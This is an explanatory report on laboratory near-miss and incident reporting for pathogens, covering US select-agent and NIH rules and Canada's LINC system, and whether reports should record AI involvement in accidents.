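# Near-miss reporting systems for laboratories and recording AI involvement in incidents

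## What laboratory incident reports are for and why AI raises a new question

Laboratory incident reporting means recording what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, in a laboratory that handles pathogens or toxins, and passing the record to someone with a duty to act on it, such as a safety officer, an institutional committee, a funder or a government agency. These laboratories diagnose patients, track outbreaks, test vaccines and study how microbes cause disease. Their staff sometimes prick themselves with needles, breathe in droplets or fall ill from the organisms they study, but nobody knows how often. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023), a commentary on the first global investigation of reported accidents, describes poor recording worldwide. Many countries have no reporting requirement, and even in well-resourced countries reports are often poor.

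AI systems have begun to advise on, design and carry out some laboratory work. That raises the question of whether an incident report should record their part in the work.

### Events, agents and containment

A cracked tube illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose a technician spins a tube of *Salmonella* in a centrifuge and it cracks. If the rotor's sealed lid holds the liquid, and the technician notices the crack and opens the lid inside a safety cabinet, the event is a **near miss**, meaning it could have caused an exposure, infection or release but did not. If the technician opens the lid on the bench and liquid splashes onto their lips, that is an **exposure**, meaning contact with, or closeness to, a pathogen or toxin that could cause infection or poisoning. If the technician falls ill with the same strain a few days later, the exposure has led to a **laboratory-acquired infection**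 (LAI), an infection caught through laboratory work. If someone throws the broken tube in the ordinary rubbish and it leaves the building with live bacteria on it, that is a **release**, the escape of a pathogen or toxin from the barriers meant to hold it.

An **incident** is any unplanned event that a reporting system accepts, from a near miss to an infection, and each system sets its own criteria. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed a new biosafety policy in August 2026, and the draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) shows how fine the distinctions can be. A minor spill of a low-risk agent, properly cleaned up and with no breach of containment, would generally need no report. A bite from a laboratory mouse in a low-containment room would be reported to the institution's own biosafety committee. An equipment failure that might have let something out of a high-containment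 room would be reported to NIH, even if the backup system worked as it should. That equipment failure is a near miss, even if it isn't called one, so it is a mistake to assume, as many people do, that reporting near misses is always voluntary.

"Low-risk" and "high-containment" refer to two separate four-level scales. Risk groups classify the agent by how it affects a healthy adult, how easily it spreads and whether medicine can prevent or treat the disease. Biosafety levels (BSL) classify the laboratory by its ventilation, doors, cabinets, protective clothing and working rules.

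| Step | Risk group (the agent) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, handwashing, basic rules |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and usually preventable or treatable, such as *Salmonella* | Limited access, and a safety cabinet for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
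| 3 | Causes serious or deadly disease for which a treatment or vaccine may exist, such as tuberculosis | Inward airflow, two sets of doors, all open handling inside a cabinet |
| 4 | Causes serious or deadly disease, usually with no treatment or vaccine, such as Marburg virus | An isolated zone where staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets |

An agent's risk group number often matches the biosafety level (BSL) at which it is handled, but not always. NIH explains that researchers often handle a risk group 3 agent at BSL-3, but a weakened strain may need less containment and a procedure that makes the agent airborne may need more. A reporting rule based on the room's biosafety level will therefore cover different events from one based on the organism's risk group.

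### Accountability and learning

People want incident reports for accountability and for learning, two aims that are in tension. Regulators, funders and the laboratory's neighbours want to know whether someone broke a rule and whether the institution responded properly. Safety specialists want to learn what nearly went wrong, what stopped it, and where else it could happen.

A report meant for accountability has to identify the laboratory, the date, the people responsible and the approval for the work. The rule for what must be reported has to be narrow and clear, because it is unfair to punish someone for not reporting an event that a reasonable person might not have recognised as reportable. The body that receives the report needs some power to inspect, fine or withdraw funding. A report meant for learning works better when people at the bench can report anything that worried them, describe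 it in their own words, and send it to a body that cannot punish anyone. In these reports, names matter little once the analyst has understood the event.

The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake, and there is no illness or contamination to alert anyone else. If reporting it could lead to that person losing their job or the institution losing a grant, they have good reason to keep quiet. But protecting reporters from these consequences can also shield a careless laboratory and leave people living nearby unable to tell which laboratory the reports describe.

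Designers of reporting systems must decide whether to require reports and whether the receiver learns the reporter's name. Under mandatory reporting, the law or a funder requires reports, with penalties for failing to report. Voluntary reporting leaves the decision to the person or institution concerned. In confidential reporting, the receiver knows who the reporter is but protects the identity and removes it from the stored record. In anonymous reporting, the receiver never knows. Anonymity feels safer to a frightened technician, but an analyst who receives an anonymous note saying that a cabinet alarm failed cannot call back to ask which model it was or whether anyone had silenced it the week before. Aviation's best-known system is confidential, so its analysts can call reporters with such questions.

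Legal compulsion also has limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the United States has no single overarching law on laboratory safety. Enforceable legal penalties exist only in the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of pathogens and toxins ("select agents") that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Much of the remaining oversight depends on funding. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, similarly criticises research oversight for applying mainly to federally funded work, which leaves gaps in regulation and visibility elsewhere.

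NIH proposes to pursue both purposes through separate channels. Under its draft, institutions would have to report serious incidents and post the reports on a public website, and those that failed to comply could lose funding. The draft also encourages institutions to send voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, secondary failures and procedural problems to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which would store them with identities removed. NIH could not use those reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident led to an environmental release or an LAI. This exception is understandable, since few people would want an actual escape to be kept confidential, but it weakens the protection. Someone who splashes a culture may not know until the following week whether they have been infected, so they cannot be sure that a report will be protected at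 the time when it would be most useful.

### Why collect near misses at all

Serious accidents are rare at any one institution, so a safety officer who learns only from infections may wait years for a single case. Near misses are more frequent and share some causes with harmful accidents, such as an ambiguous protocol, a worn seal or a new student who hasn't been trained on the centrifuge. In the global investigation that Chatham House describes, avoidable human error accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the known causes of laboratory accidents. The most common errors were inappropriate procedures, including the wrong protective equipment, inadequate training and mishandled specimens. People could notice most of these errors on occasions when they cause no harm.

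Good evidence that near misses predict worse events comes from mining, not from laboratories. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. US mines must report certain dangerous events even when nobody is injured, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than half an hour. Each additional no-injury event was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of a death at the same mine the following year. Busier mines tend to have more near misses and more deaths, and after Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and other kinds of injury, the figure fell to 2 per cent, which was still statistically significant. About three quarters of the no-injury events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone standing a few metres away.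 The study therefore supports collecting near misses that share a mechanism with the worst accidents. It offers much less support for collecting every minor mishap, such as a dropped pipette, and the wider research Yorio and Moore review on whether minor and serious events share causes is mixed.

The bolder claim that near misses and serious accidents occur in a fixed ratio has long been disputed. In 1931 the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich put the ratio at 300 incidents without injury to 29 minor injuries to one major injury, and trainers have drawn it as a triangle ever since. Many of them concluded that reducing the incidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, called that a myth. Manuele could not find Heinrich's original research, and even a co-author of the later fifth edition of Heinrich's book had worked only from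 the earlier editions, so nobody can check how Heinrich gathered or sorted the cases. Several later studies did find proportional ratios, though a study of medication errors in hospitals found no fixed one. Yorio and Moore found that whether mine injuries formed a triangle depended on how they sorted the injuries by severity and whether they allowed for the size of the mine. They concluded that fewer minor events should bring fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion. That seems right for laboratories too. A run of near misses is a warning, but no one can use Heinrich's ratio to forecast infections from it.

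Manuele also disputed Heinrich's claim that workers' unsafe acts cause 88 per cent of accidents, and this matters for what a form should ask. An investigator who stops at the nearest human mistake will retrain the worker and leave the cause in place. After reviewing more than 1,700 incident investigation reports, Manuele concluded that most of the problems come from the design of the work and from decisions made above the worker's level. By that standard, an investigation of a laboratory accident should begin with "human error" and go on to ask, for example, why the technician chose the wrong gloves and who wrote the protocol. Until recently, the protocol's author was always a person.

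### The question AI adds

On 25 August 2026 the research institute GovAI published *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, in which Sudarshan and Hersman ask for more attention to accidents and other unintended harm, which AI policy had largely overlooked. Most assessments of AI and biology had concentrated on deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a pathogen.

The report notes that laboratory accidents have long been a source of biological harm, in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. It argues that AI is likely to increase the volume and speed of biological work, with more people attempting more ambitious experiments. The expected number of accidents is the number of experiments multiplied by the average chance that an experiment goes wrong, so the expected number rises with the number of experiments if that chance stays the same. The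 chance may also rise, because AI may draw in what the report calls "grey zone" actors: under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who mean no harm but work outside, or at the edge of, normal safety rules.

Others had made parts of this case. CNAS (2024), a Washington security think tank, warned that automated laboratories could fail in the same ways as other complex automated systems, and that competition could put speed ahead of safety. IDSA (2026), an Indian defence research institute, describes enthusiasts who try a "harmless" experiment in the kitchen, relying on a chatbot's confident but wrong answer. By October, the Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) had made a similar point about accidents to a general policy audience.

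It is not yet clear how much of this argument is true. Automation could lower the chance of harm per experiment, since fewer people would be exposed to hazards such as needles in a laboratory that runs with little or no active human participation, as the Congressional Research Service describes. The claim that AI lets more people do advanced work has had one direct test, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. That result is evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since. The trial also measured success, whereas the accident argument needs only more attempts, because a beginner who fails to grow a culture has still handled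 it.

One of GovAI's four priority proposals is a central taxonomy and registry of AI-bio incidents and near misses. The taxonomy would give laboratories shared categories for describing events, and the registry would collect their reports. GovAI would build this system on existing mechanisms, such as the Federal Select Agent Program, but with broader participation and coverage of work that uses AI. The other three proposals concern safety certificates for access to high-risk AI models, containment standards for self-driving laboratories, and checks by insurers, funders and investors. A related proposal in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) would put activity logs and incident reporting at the point where software controls laboratory equipment.

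The choice of what to build the registry on again raises the conflict between accountability and learning. The Select Agent Program relies on legal duties and penalties, and it covers listed agents at registered institutions. An unregistered hobbyist has no duty under it and would have good reason to avoid a registry that looked like an extension of it. To get reports from people in the grey zone, a registry would need to make reporting voluntary and strongly protect those who report, which would make it closer to NIH's proposed near-miss centre than to the Select Agent Program.

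It would also need someone to ask about AI. NIH's draft policy mentions AI in its definition of novel organisms, but the draft incident form that NIH published with it, six days before GovAI's report, has no question about AI. Such a question could cover either AI involvement or AI contribution. AI involvement is the fact that an AI system advised on, designed, controlled or monitored the work in which an incident occurred, whether or not it helped cause the incident. AI contribution is a judgement, made after investigation, that the system's output or action helped cause the incident. A technician who followed a chatbot's instructions for diluting disinfectant can report the involvement the same afternoon. An investigator may need weeks to establish whether the dilution was wrong and whether that is why the bacteria survived.

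## Mandatory reporting in the United States: select agents and NIH-funded research

Two federal systems require American laboratories to report accidents with pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program applies to anyone who holds a listed agent. NIH's rules cover many more kinds of organism, but only at institutions that receive NIH funding. An accident can fall under both systems, only one, or neither, as is currently the case for a splash of ordinary *Salmonella* from a cracked centrifuge tube.

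### What counts as a theft, a loss or a release

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the select-agent programme. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register with one of them, and everyone who will have access to the agent must pass a records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

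Section 73.19 of Title 42 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Select Agents and Toxins*, 2005) requires a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss to notify CDC or APHIS, as well as law enforcement, immediately, even if it has since found the material or knows who took it. The regulation does not define "theft" or "loss". The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 describes theft as unauthorised taking and loss as a failure to account for the material. A loss can therefore be only a record-keeping error, as when someone destroys a vial and forgets to update the inventory.

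A release is reportable if it causes an occupational exposure or if the agent gets outside the "primary barriers" of the containment area, such as a biosafety cabinet. Occupational exposure includes any "reasonably anticipated" contact with the skin, eyes or mucous membranes, any entry through the skin, as from a needle, and any inhalation of an aerosol, that may result from an employee's duties. A release can be reportable even if nobody falls ill and there is no proof that the agent entered anyone's body.

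Suppose the cracked centrifuge tube held the select agent *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. If the sealed lid holds the liquid and the technician opens it inside a cabinet, the agent stays behind the primary barrier and nobody has contact with it, so section 73.19 requires no report. If the technician opens the lid on the bench, the event is a reportable release because the agent has left the primary barrier, even if everyone in the room wore a respirator and the ventilation kept the bacteria inside the laboratory.

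That threshold covers some events that most people would call near misses, but it leaves out many others. Laboratories don't have to report a torn glove that a worker notices before picking up a culture, a cabinet alarm that fails while the cabinet is empty, or a wrong disinfectant dilution in a protocol that a colleague spots before anyone uses it. They must record some near misses that they don't have to report. For example, if a procedure meant to kill an agent fails, the laboratory must keep a written description of its investigation and corrective actions. It must keep these records for three years, and federal inspectors can copy them.

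### How a report travels

The laboratory gives the first notice by telephone, fax or email, or through eFSAP, the programme's secure online system. According to eCFR, notice of a release must include the agent and its strain, the estimated quantity, the time and duration, where the agent went, the building and room, how many people it may have exposed, the laboratory's response and any remaining hazards. The laboratory then has seven calendar days to submit the full report, APHIS/CDC Form 3.

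In a registered laboratory, this work falls to the Responsible Official, whom the institution has given the authority to ensure that it follows the rules. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Quick Reference Guide*, the official can open the first notice in eFSAP, add to it as facts emerge and submit it as the completed form. Unregistered laboratories have the same duty to report. For example, a hospital that grows *Francisella* from a patient's blood before anyone suspects tularaemia must report any exposure, and its laboratory supervisor can sign the form.

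Programme staff then review each release to judge whether it could have caused an occupational exposure. They notify the FBI of every theft or loss. If a report or an inspection reveals serious violations, the programme can agree a corrective action plan with the laboratory, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it for civil penalties. The programme later makes the incident public as part of a total in its annual report.

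### What Form 3 records

The version of the form in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin* has five sections and an appendix. A laboratory completes sections A and B for every incident, then whichever of C, D and E applies.

| Part of Form 3 | What the laboratory enters |
|---|---|
| A. Entity | Name and address; responsible official or laboratory supervisor, with telephone and email; principal investigator |
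| B. Incident | Date, time and location; date and method of the first notice; agent, strain, quantity and whether it is recombinant; type of incident; severity, from negligible to high; biosafety level; any linked transfer or identification report |
| C. Release | Type of release; barriers the agent passed; any threat to public, animal or plant health; protective equipment and how many people wore it; number of people, animals or plants exposed; any resulting infection or outbreak; medical care and number of people who received it; internal investigation and root causes; corrective actions |
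| D. Loss | Type of loss; police and FBI contacts; whether the material turned up and how long it was missing; date of the last inventory; any potential exposure |
| E. Theft | Forced entry, insider involvement or unauthorised access; police and FBI contacts; whether the laboratory recovered the material; any potential exposure |
| Appendix 1 | A detailed account and timeline, without personal information |

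Some of these fields would be easy to count, such as the type of release, which is a set of tick-boxes: animal bite or scratch, failure of protective equipment, spill, needlestick or other sharp, failed inactivation, equipment failure, damaged package, failed decontamination, unintended exposure of animals or plants, work on an open bench, and "other". Severity is harder to compare between laboratories. The quick reference guide only tells them to pick the level that fits best and suggests that they may consider impact and consequences, so one official could rate an incident "low" that another would rate "moderate".

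The form collects much less structured information about an accident's causes than about its consequences. It has one free-text box for the internal investigation and any root causes. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 3 Guidance Document* tells laboratories to fill in this box if they have begun an investigation, but offers no categories of cause. Corrective actions have tick-boxes, including retraining, a new procedure, new equipment and a revised risk assessment. An analyst could therefore count how often laboratories retrained someone, but would have to read the narratives to learn whether the original instructions were wrong.

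Form 3 has no field for AI or any other software. A laboratory could mention an AI system under "other", in the root-cause box or in the timeline, but the form does not prompt it to. The form's current approval expires on 28 February 2027. CDC and APHIS will need a new approval to keep collecting these reports, and they could revise the questions when they seek it.

The form offers little to a worker who fears the consequences of reporting. It identifies the laboratory and the principal investigator, and the person who signs it must certify that it is true and can be fined or imprisoned for knowingly false statements. The regulation also requires laboratories to give staff the contact details of two government hotlines, run by the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments. Workers who do not trust their employer to report can use these to raise safety or security concerns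 anonymously. The Federal Select Agent Program counts one hotline report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015, although thousands of people have access to select agents at any time. It is unclear from the count alone whether staff have few concerns or doubt that a complaint will stay anonymous in a laboratory where only a few people know about the event.

### What the select-agent numbers show

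The programme's annual reports for 2018 and 2020 allow a rough comparison with 2024.

| Year | Losses | Releases | Releases from registered entities | Releases from others | Releases with occupational exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 193 | 66 | 127 | – |
| 2020 | 13 | 158 | – | – | 134 |
| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 83 | 190 | 231 |

A dash means that the figure is not given here. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024.

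Reported releases rose by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2024, and unregistered laboratories accounted for 63 of the 80 additional reports. A decline in safety, better recognition of select agents in hospitals, or greater awareness of the duty to report could each explain the rise. The low figure for 2020 is also hard to interpret, because the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted both research and diagnosis that year.

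Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material. The programme still notified the FBI of all nine, along with five other security matters that year, including a trespasser who never reached the registered rooms and a suspected phishing email. The programme accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a real theft, but it does not seek reports of safety near misses as broadly.

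At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered entities and 8,902 people with approved access. Of the 273 releases, 83 happened at registered entities, or about one for every three entities and one for every 107 approved people. The other 190 happened elsewhere, so including them would make the rate misleading. Even these rates are a poor measure of risk, because a person with approval may handle cultures every day or may hardly enter the laboratory.

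Programme staff agreed with the reporting laboratories that 42 of the 273 releases carried minimal or no risk of occupational exposure. These are the closest to near misses in the published figures. The other 231 did involve exposure, and after 224 of them the laboratories provided 945 people with medical services ranging from symptom checks to antibiotics. None of the releases made anyone ill or spread to other people, which is reassuring, but it is unclear how many people the antibiotics protected and how many were never in danger.

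The annual report divides the 945 people between 41 registered and 190 unregistered entities, which adds up to 231, not 224. The most likely explanation is that the breakdown covers all the releases with exposure, including the seven after which nobody needed medical services. If so, every release from an unregistered laboratory involved an exposure, while about half of those from registered laboratories did not.

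That pattern would make sense, because staff in a registered laboratory know which agent they are handling and can report a spill outside the cabinet at once, even if nobody was exposed. In a hospital laboratory, people may work with an unidentified culture on an open bench for some time before a test identifies it, and by then several of them have been near it. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical services, an average of more than four per release, compared with fewer than two in registered laboratories. If Form 3 included a question about AI, most of the answers about releases would therefore come from laboratories that had not planned to handle a select agent. The answers would provide more information about AI in diagnostic work than about AI in the design of dangerous experiments.

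The annual report also leaves out much of what laboratories enter on the form. It lists bites, spills, equipment failures and needlesticks as examples of causes, but gives no number for any of them. It does not tabulate root causes or corrective actions either. If a question about AI were added to the form, the public would get figures on AI only if CDC and APHIS also decided to publish the answers.

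Counts from 2025 onwards may not be comparable with these. CDC's January 2024 notice, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, proposed removing three agents from the select agent list, and three species of *Brucella* that were on the list in 2024 were not in the regulation as of August 2026. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a fever that people catch from livestock, and hospital laboratories often encounter it unexpectedly. The three species made up 240 of the 1,391 identifications that laboratories reported to CDC in 2024. Reported releases could fall after the change simply because laboratories no longer have to report exposures to these species.

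The 2025 figures will be the first to show the effect. As of 21 July 2026, CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* listed no annual report for 2025. The six most recent reports all came out between September and November of the year after the one they covered, so the 2025 report would normally appear in autumn 2026.

### What NIH requires now

NIH's existing rules, the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, grew out of the early debates about genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago and still cover only research with engineered or synthetic genetic material. If an institution receives NIH support for any such research, the rules apply to all of it, including projects that NIH does not fund.

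Each institution must have an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), which reviews the research and any incidents that arise from it. Under the Guidelines, the institution must report significant problems, violations, and significant research-related accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days. It must immediately report spills and accidents that lead to an overt exposure at BSL-2, such as a needlestick or a splash in the eye, or to an overt or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

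If a graduate student working at BSL-2 pricks a finger with a needle containing a genetically modified virus, the accident must be reported to NIH immediately. NIH's rules would require no report if the needle contained the natural virus, even though the natural virus could be more dangerous. The technician's cracked tube of *Salmonella* would not have to be reported under these rules either, because the strain is neither engineered nor on the select-agent list.

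### What the draft policy would change

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed a policy that would replace the Guidelines and close that gap for NIH-funded institutions. The draft covers laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause human disease; toxins or prions; or genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants. It would apply to all such research at an institution that receives any NIH funding.

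Institutions would have to notify NIH of certain incidents "within 24 hours or as soon as the institution becomes aware", and send a full report within 30 days. The draft lists these events:

- a confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection;
- a loss of containment or a release that could put the community at risk;
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including possible exposures that involve an injury or medical treatment, possible releases after an equipment failure, and inventory or security problems that may affect public health;
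- an exposure at BSL-2 that needs treatment specific to the agent, beyond basic first aid;
- a compliance violation at any biosafety level, such as starting work without the IBC's approval.

The requirement has an exception for infections that are not the subject of the research. For example, if a monkey bit a worker who then received preventive treatment for herpes B, a virus that some monkeys carry, NIH would not require a report unless the worker became infected.

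The IBC alone would review less serious incidents, such as animal bites, animal escapes and accidents needing only first aid in BSL-1 and BSL-2 rooms. It would decide whether the laboratory responded properly and whether the laboratory needs new precautions.

At BSL-2, then, a medical decision often determines whether an exposure must be reported to NIH. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for the technician with *Salmonella* on their lips, the exposure has required agent-specific treatment and must be reported to NIH within a day. If the doctor advises the technician to wait for symptoms, the report could stay with the IBC. But the draft does not define a "potential" laboratory-acquired infection, and a cautious safety officer could reasonably decide that any swallowed pathogen is one. Two institutions could handle the same splash differently, and NIH's counts would then partly reflect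 how cautious their doctors and safety officers are.

The draft would require much more public disclosure than the select-agent programme does. Institutions would have to post every incident report, including those that stay with the IBC, on their own websites for at least five years, along with any response from NIH. They would post each report within 30 days of NIH's final response or, if NIH is not involved, within 30 days of finishing their own review. NIH would also publish an annual summary of incidents to show trends.

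The draft does not require institutions to send reports of minor incidents to NIH, so a researcher studying these incidents might still have to collect the reports from individual university websites.

### The template

Institutions would have to use a standard form. The draft template from NIH (2026) has four parts. For the first notice, the institution completes as much as it can of Parts 1 and 2. For the final report, it must complete all four parts, writing "not applicable" where a part does not apply.

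Part 1 contains the institution's name and its own number for the report, the date of the incident, the principal investigator, any NIH grant and programme officer, and the dates the IBC approved the research and reviewed the incident.

In Part 2, the institution classifies the incident. It marks the approved biosafety level, or that the IBC never approved the work, and selects the type of event. The options include missing approval, a breach of containment conditions, several routes of exposure, failed decontamination, equipment failure, failure of protective equipment, loss of containment, loss of material or animals, and a spill. The institution also names the agent and strain and marks which other bodies have received a report. The boxes for CDC and the Department of Agriculture suggest that NIH expects some accidents to be reported through both federal systems.

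In Part 3, the narrative, NIH asks for a timeline, the general location, the job titles of the people present, what they did immediately afterwards, their relevant training, the protective equipment in use, and any equipment failure, injury, illness or medical care. The institution must also identify the standard operating procedures for the work and explain whether anyone departed from them. That question works well when somebody ignored a sound procedure, but if the technician exactly followed a procedure that was wrong, the correct answer is "no deviation", which doesn't reveal the cause.

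In Part 4, the institution describes the root cause and the corrective actions, with dates for any it has not yet taken. As on Form 3, the root cause is free text. The template allows no attachments, so an institution could describe a faulty protocol or an instrument's log but not submit either with the report.

NIH asks institutions to write these reports in plain language because the public will read them. Institutions may redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security. They cannot redact information that is already widely available, such as the principal investigator's name or the agents used in the research, even when those are select agents. The reports identify workers by job title instead of name. That may be enough to keep a worker anonymous in a large department, but if the named investigator has only one graduate student, every colleague will know who "graduate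 student" is. The student's accident would then be public for at least five years, which gives the student a strong reason not to report it.

### Where AI appears

The template has no item on AI. The draft policy mentions AI only in its definition of a "novel agent or organism", which is one that does not exist in nature and was deliberately designed. The definition's examples include organisms "generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence", but an organism designed without AI would also meet the definition.

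The definition matters before an experiment begins, because if a novel agent has no established risk group or containment level, the IBC must ask NIH to set one before approving the work. NIH might therefore know from the start that AI helped to design an unusual virus. It would not know that a chatbot wrote the cleaning instructions, or that software set the centrifuge speed, for work with a familiar pathogen. If the unusual virus later escaped, the incident template would still have no question about how it was designed.

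NIH took comments on the policy and the template until 19 October 2026. The new duties would begin six months after NIH publishes a final version, so they cannot apply to any laboratory before April 2027. The existing Guidelines apply until the new duties take effect.

### Who owes a report to neither system

Even the final policy would leave large gaps if NIH kept the scope it proposed. A private company with no NIH funding that grows tuberculosis bacteria, which are not a select agent, would not have to report to either system when a worker inhales them. A hobbyist who cultures *Salmonella* at home would not have to report an exposure either. A hospital laboratory that handles *Salmonella* only to diagnose patients would also be excluded, because NIH's policy covers research. Workplace-safety law or local rules may require some of these employers to record an injury, but those records do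 not enter the select-agent or NIH figures.

The select-agent rules also have exemptions. CDC can exempt weakened strains, and under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a principal investigator can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, outside most of the programme's requirements. The draft policy would generally cover research with that toxin at a university with NIH grants, but neither system would cover an accidental exposure to the same small quantity at a company without them.

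These gaps matter for AI because GovAI's "grey zone" actors are likely to fall into them. An AI question on Form 3 and on NIH's template would mainly reach universities, government laboratories and hospitals, most of which already have safety staff. In its draft, NIH encourages everyone else to follow the draft's principles voluntarily, and it asked commenters how to persuade them.

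## Canada's national incident notification system

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 generally requires a licence to grow bacteria such as *Salmonella* or those that cause tuberculosis, whether the work is done by a private company, a hospital diagnosing patients or a hobbyist at home. The Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) enforces the Act and, since December 2015, has collected incident reports from licence holders through a national system called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada (LINC).

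### Who needs a licence and what they must report

A laboratory needs a licence to work with any human pathogen in risk group 2 or above, or with a listed toxin, though the law exempts some facilities. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, count 1,052 active licences in 2024. Of these, 975 were for risk group 2, 71 for risk group 3, two for risk group 4 and four for "security sensitive" agents, Canada's counterpart to select agents.

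The duty to report covers cultures but not raw samples. If a technician pricks a finger on a needle that holds a patient's blood, a report to LINC is voluntary. If the needle holds bacteria grown from that blood, the report is mandatory. As Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) set out in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, mandatory reports come in three kinds:

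- **Exposure reports** cover actual or possible exposures, including any infection that follows.
- **Non-exposure reports** cover a pathogen that a laboratory possesses, produces or releases by accident, one that is missing or stolen, and a security-sensitive shipment that is more than 24 hours late.
- **"Other" reports** mostly give notice of changes that could affect containment, so they may describe planned building work and no accident at all.

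A spill inside the laboratory is not a reportable release, because the law covers only releases "from the facility". It has to be reported to LINC only if it may have exposed someone. When a parliamentary committee was examining the original bill, one member proposed adding the words "from the facility" because some stakeholders were worried about having to report simple spills, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

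Canada lowered its threshold for reporting incidents on 25 March 2026. Before then, a licence holder had to report an incident if there was "reason to believe" that it had, or might have, caused disease. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) now requires a report on "reasonable grounds to suspect". According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Incident Reporting Threshold Shift*, the lower standard leaves less doubt about when to report, especially while the consequences are still unclear. It should help in cases like that of the technician who has *Salmonella* on their lips but no symptoms yet. It will also make the 2026 figures harder to compare with earlier ones, since reports could rise even if accidents do not.

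### From first notice to follow-up report

Suppose the technician works in a licensed Canadian hospital. If the centrifuge's sealed lid holds the liquid and nobody touches it, the hospital does not report the event to LINC, but it still has to investigate and keep a record. In the *Canadian Biosafety Guideline* (2017), the Public Health Agency of Canada calls such an event a near miss and explains that documenting it lets investigators look back for a missed exposure if someone who stood nearby later falls ill.

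If the liquid splashes onto the technician's lips, the technician must tell the licence holder without delay. The hospital then decides whether the technician may have inhaled, swallowed, absorbed or been injected with the bacteria. The site's biological safety officer usually files the notification through PHAC's online portal.

The notification is due "without delay", which the guideline explains as "as soon as reasonably possible". In practice, notification takes longer than the 24 hours NIH proposes. Tran and colleagues found a median of five days between incident and report in 2024, down from 16 days in 2016, and the slowest report took 57 days. Some of that delay is unavoidable when a laboratory has yet to identify the culture.

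The hospital then has 30 days from the notification to submit a follow-up report, or 15 days if the agent is security-sensitive. It must meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished, and it can send further reports later. The questions about root causes appear only once the reporter marks the investigation as complete, so a laboratory that files on time and never updates its report may never record any causes.

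The Act bars the use of a report in later criminal proceedings against the person who provided it, with one exception. The Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) states in its *2024 Annual Surveillance Report on Exposure Incidents* that reporting an incident will not trigger enforcement against licence holders, but that failing to report one may. Penalties range from a formal notice to loss of the licence, fines and prosecution. PHAC's inspectors also compare a laboratory's internal incident records with its reports to LINC, so they may find incidents that the laboratory recorded but did not report.

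These protections mainly help the institution. The form leaves out the names of exposed workers, but PHAC's promise does not stop an employer from disciplining the technician.

### What the form records

| Stage | What the laboratory enters |
|---|---|
| Notification | Exposure, or suspected or confirmed infection; licence and containment level; date and location; type of occurrence; main activity; agent and strain; travel by those exposed; decontamination; a description of events; the reporter's role in the incident |
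| Follow-up: people | Number affected; route of exposure; symptoms and recovery; treatment; each person's job, education and years of experience; any spread to colleagues, family or community |
| Follow-up: risk | Severity and likelihood of recurrence, each from 1 to 5; whether the incident could have been worse; which safeguards prevented that |
| Follow-up: causes | Investigation team and status; root causes; corrective actions; earlier incidents of the same kind and why the fixes failed |

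Canadian laboratories enter much more about causes than the American forms collect, since those have only a single free-text box for the root cause. Canadian laboratories work through six categories and tick specific faults under each. Most incidents have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Root cause | Examples of faults a laboratory can report | Share of exposure incidents, 2024 |
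|---|---|---|
| Human factors | A shortcut, a slip, confusing displays, heavy workload | 62% |
| Standard operating procedures | Ignored, unknown to staff, unclear, missing, or followed but wrong for the task | 38% |
| Equipment | Poor design, poor maintenance, unsuitable use, inadequate testing | 34% |
| Training | Absent, insufficient, or not completed | 32% |
| Management and oversight | Too little supervision, no audit, weak risk assessment | 28% |
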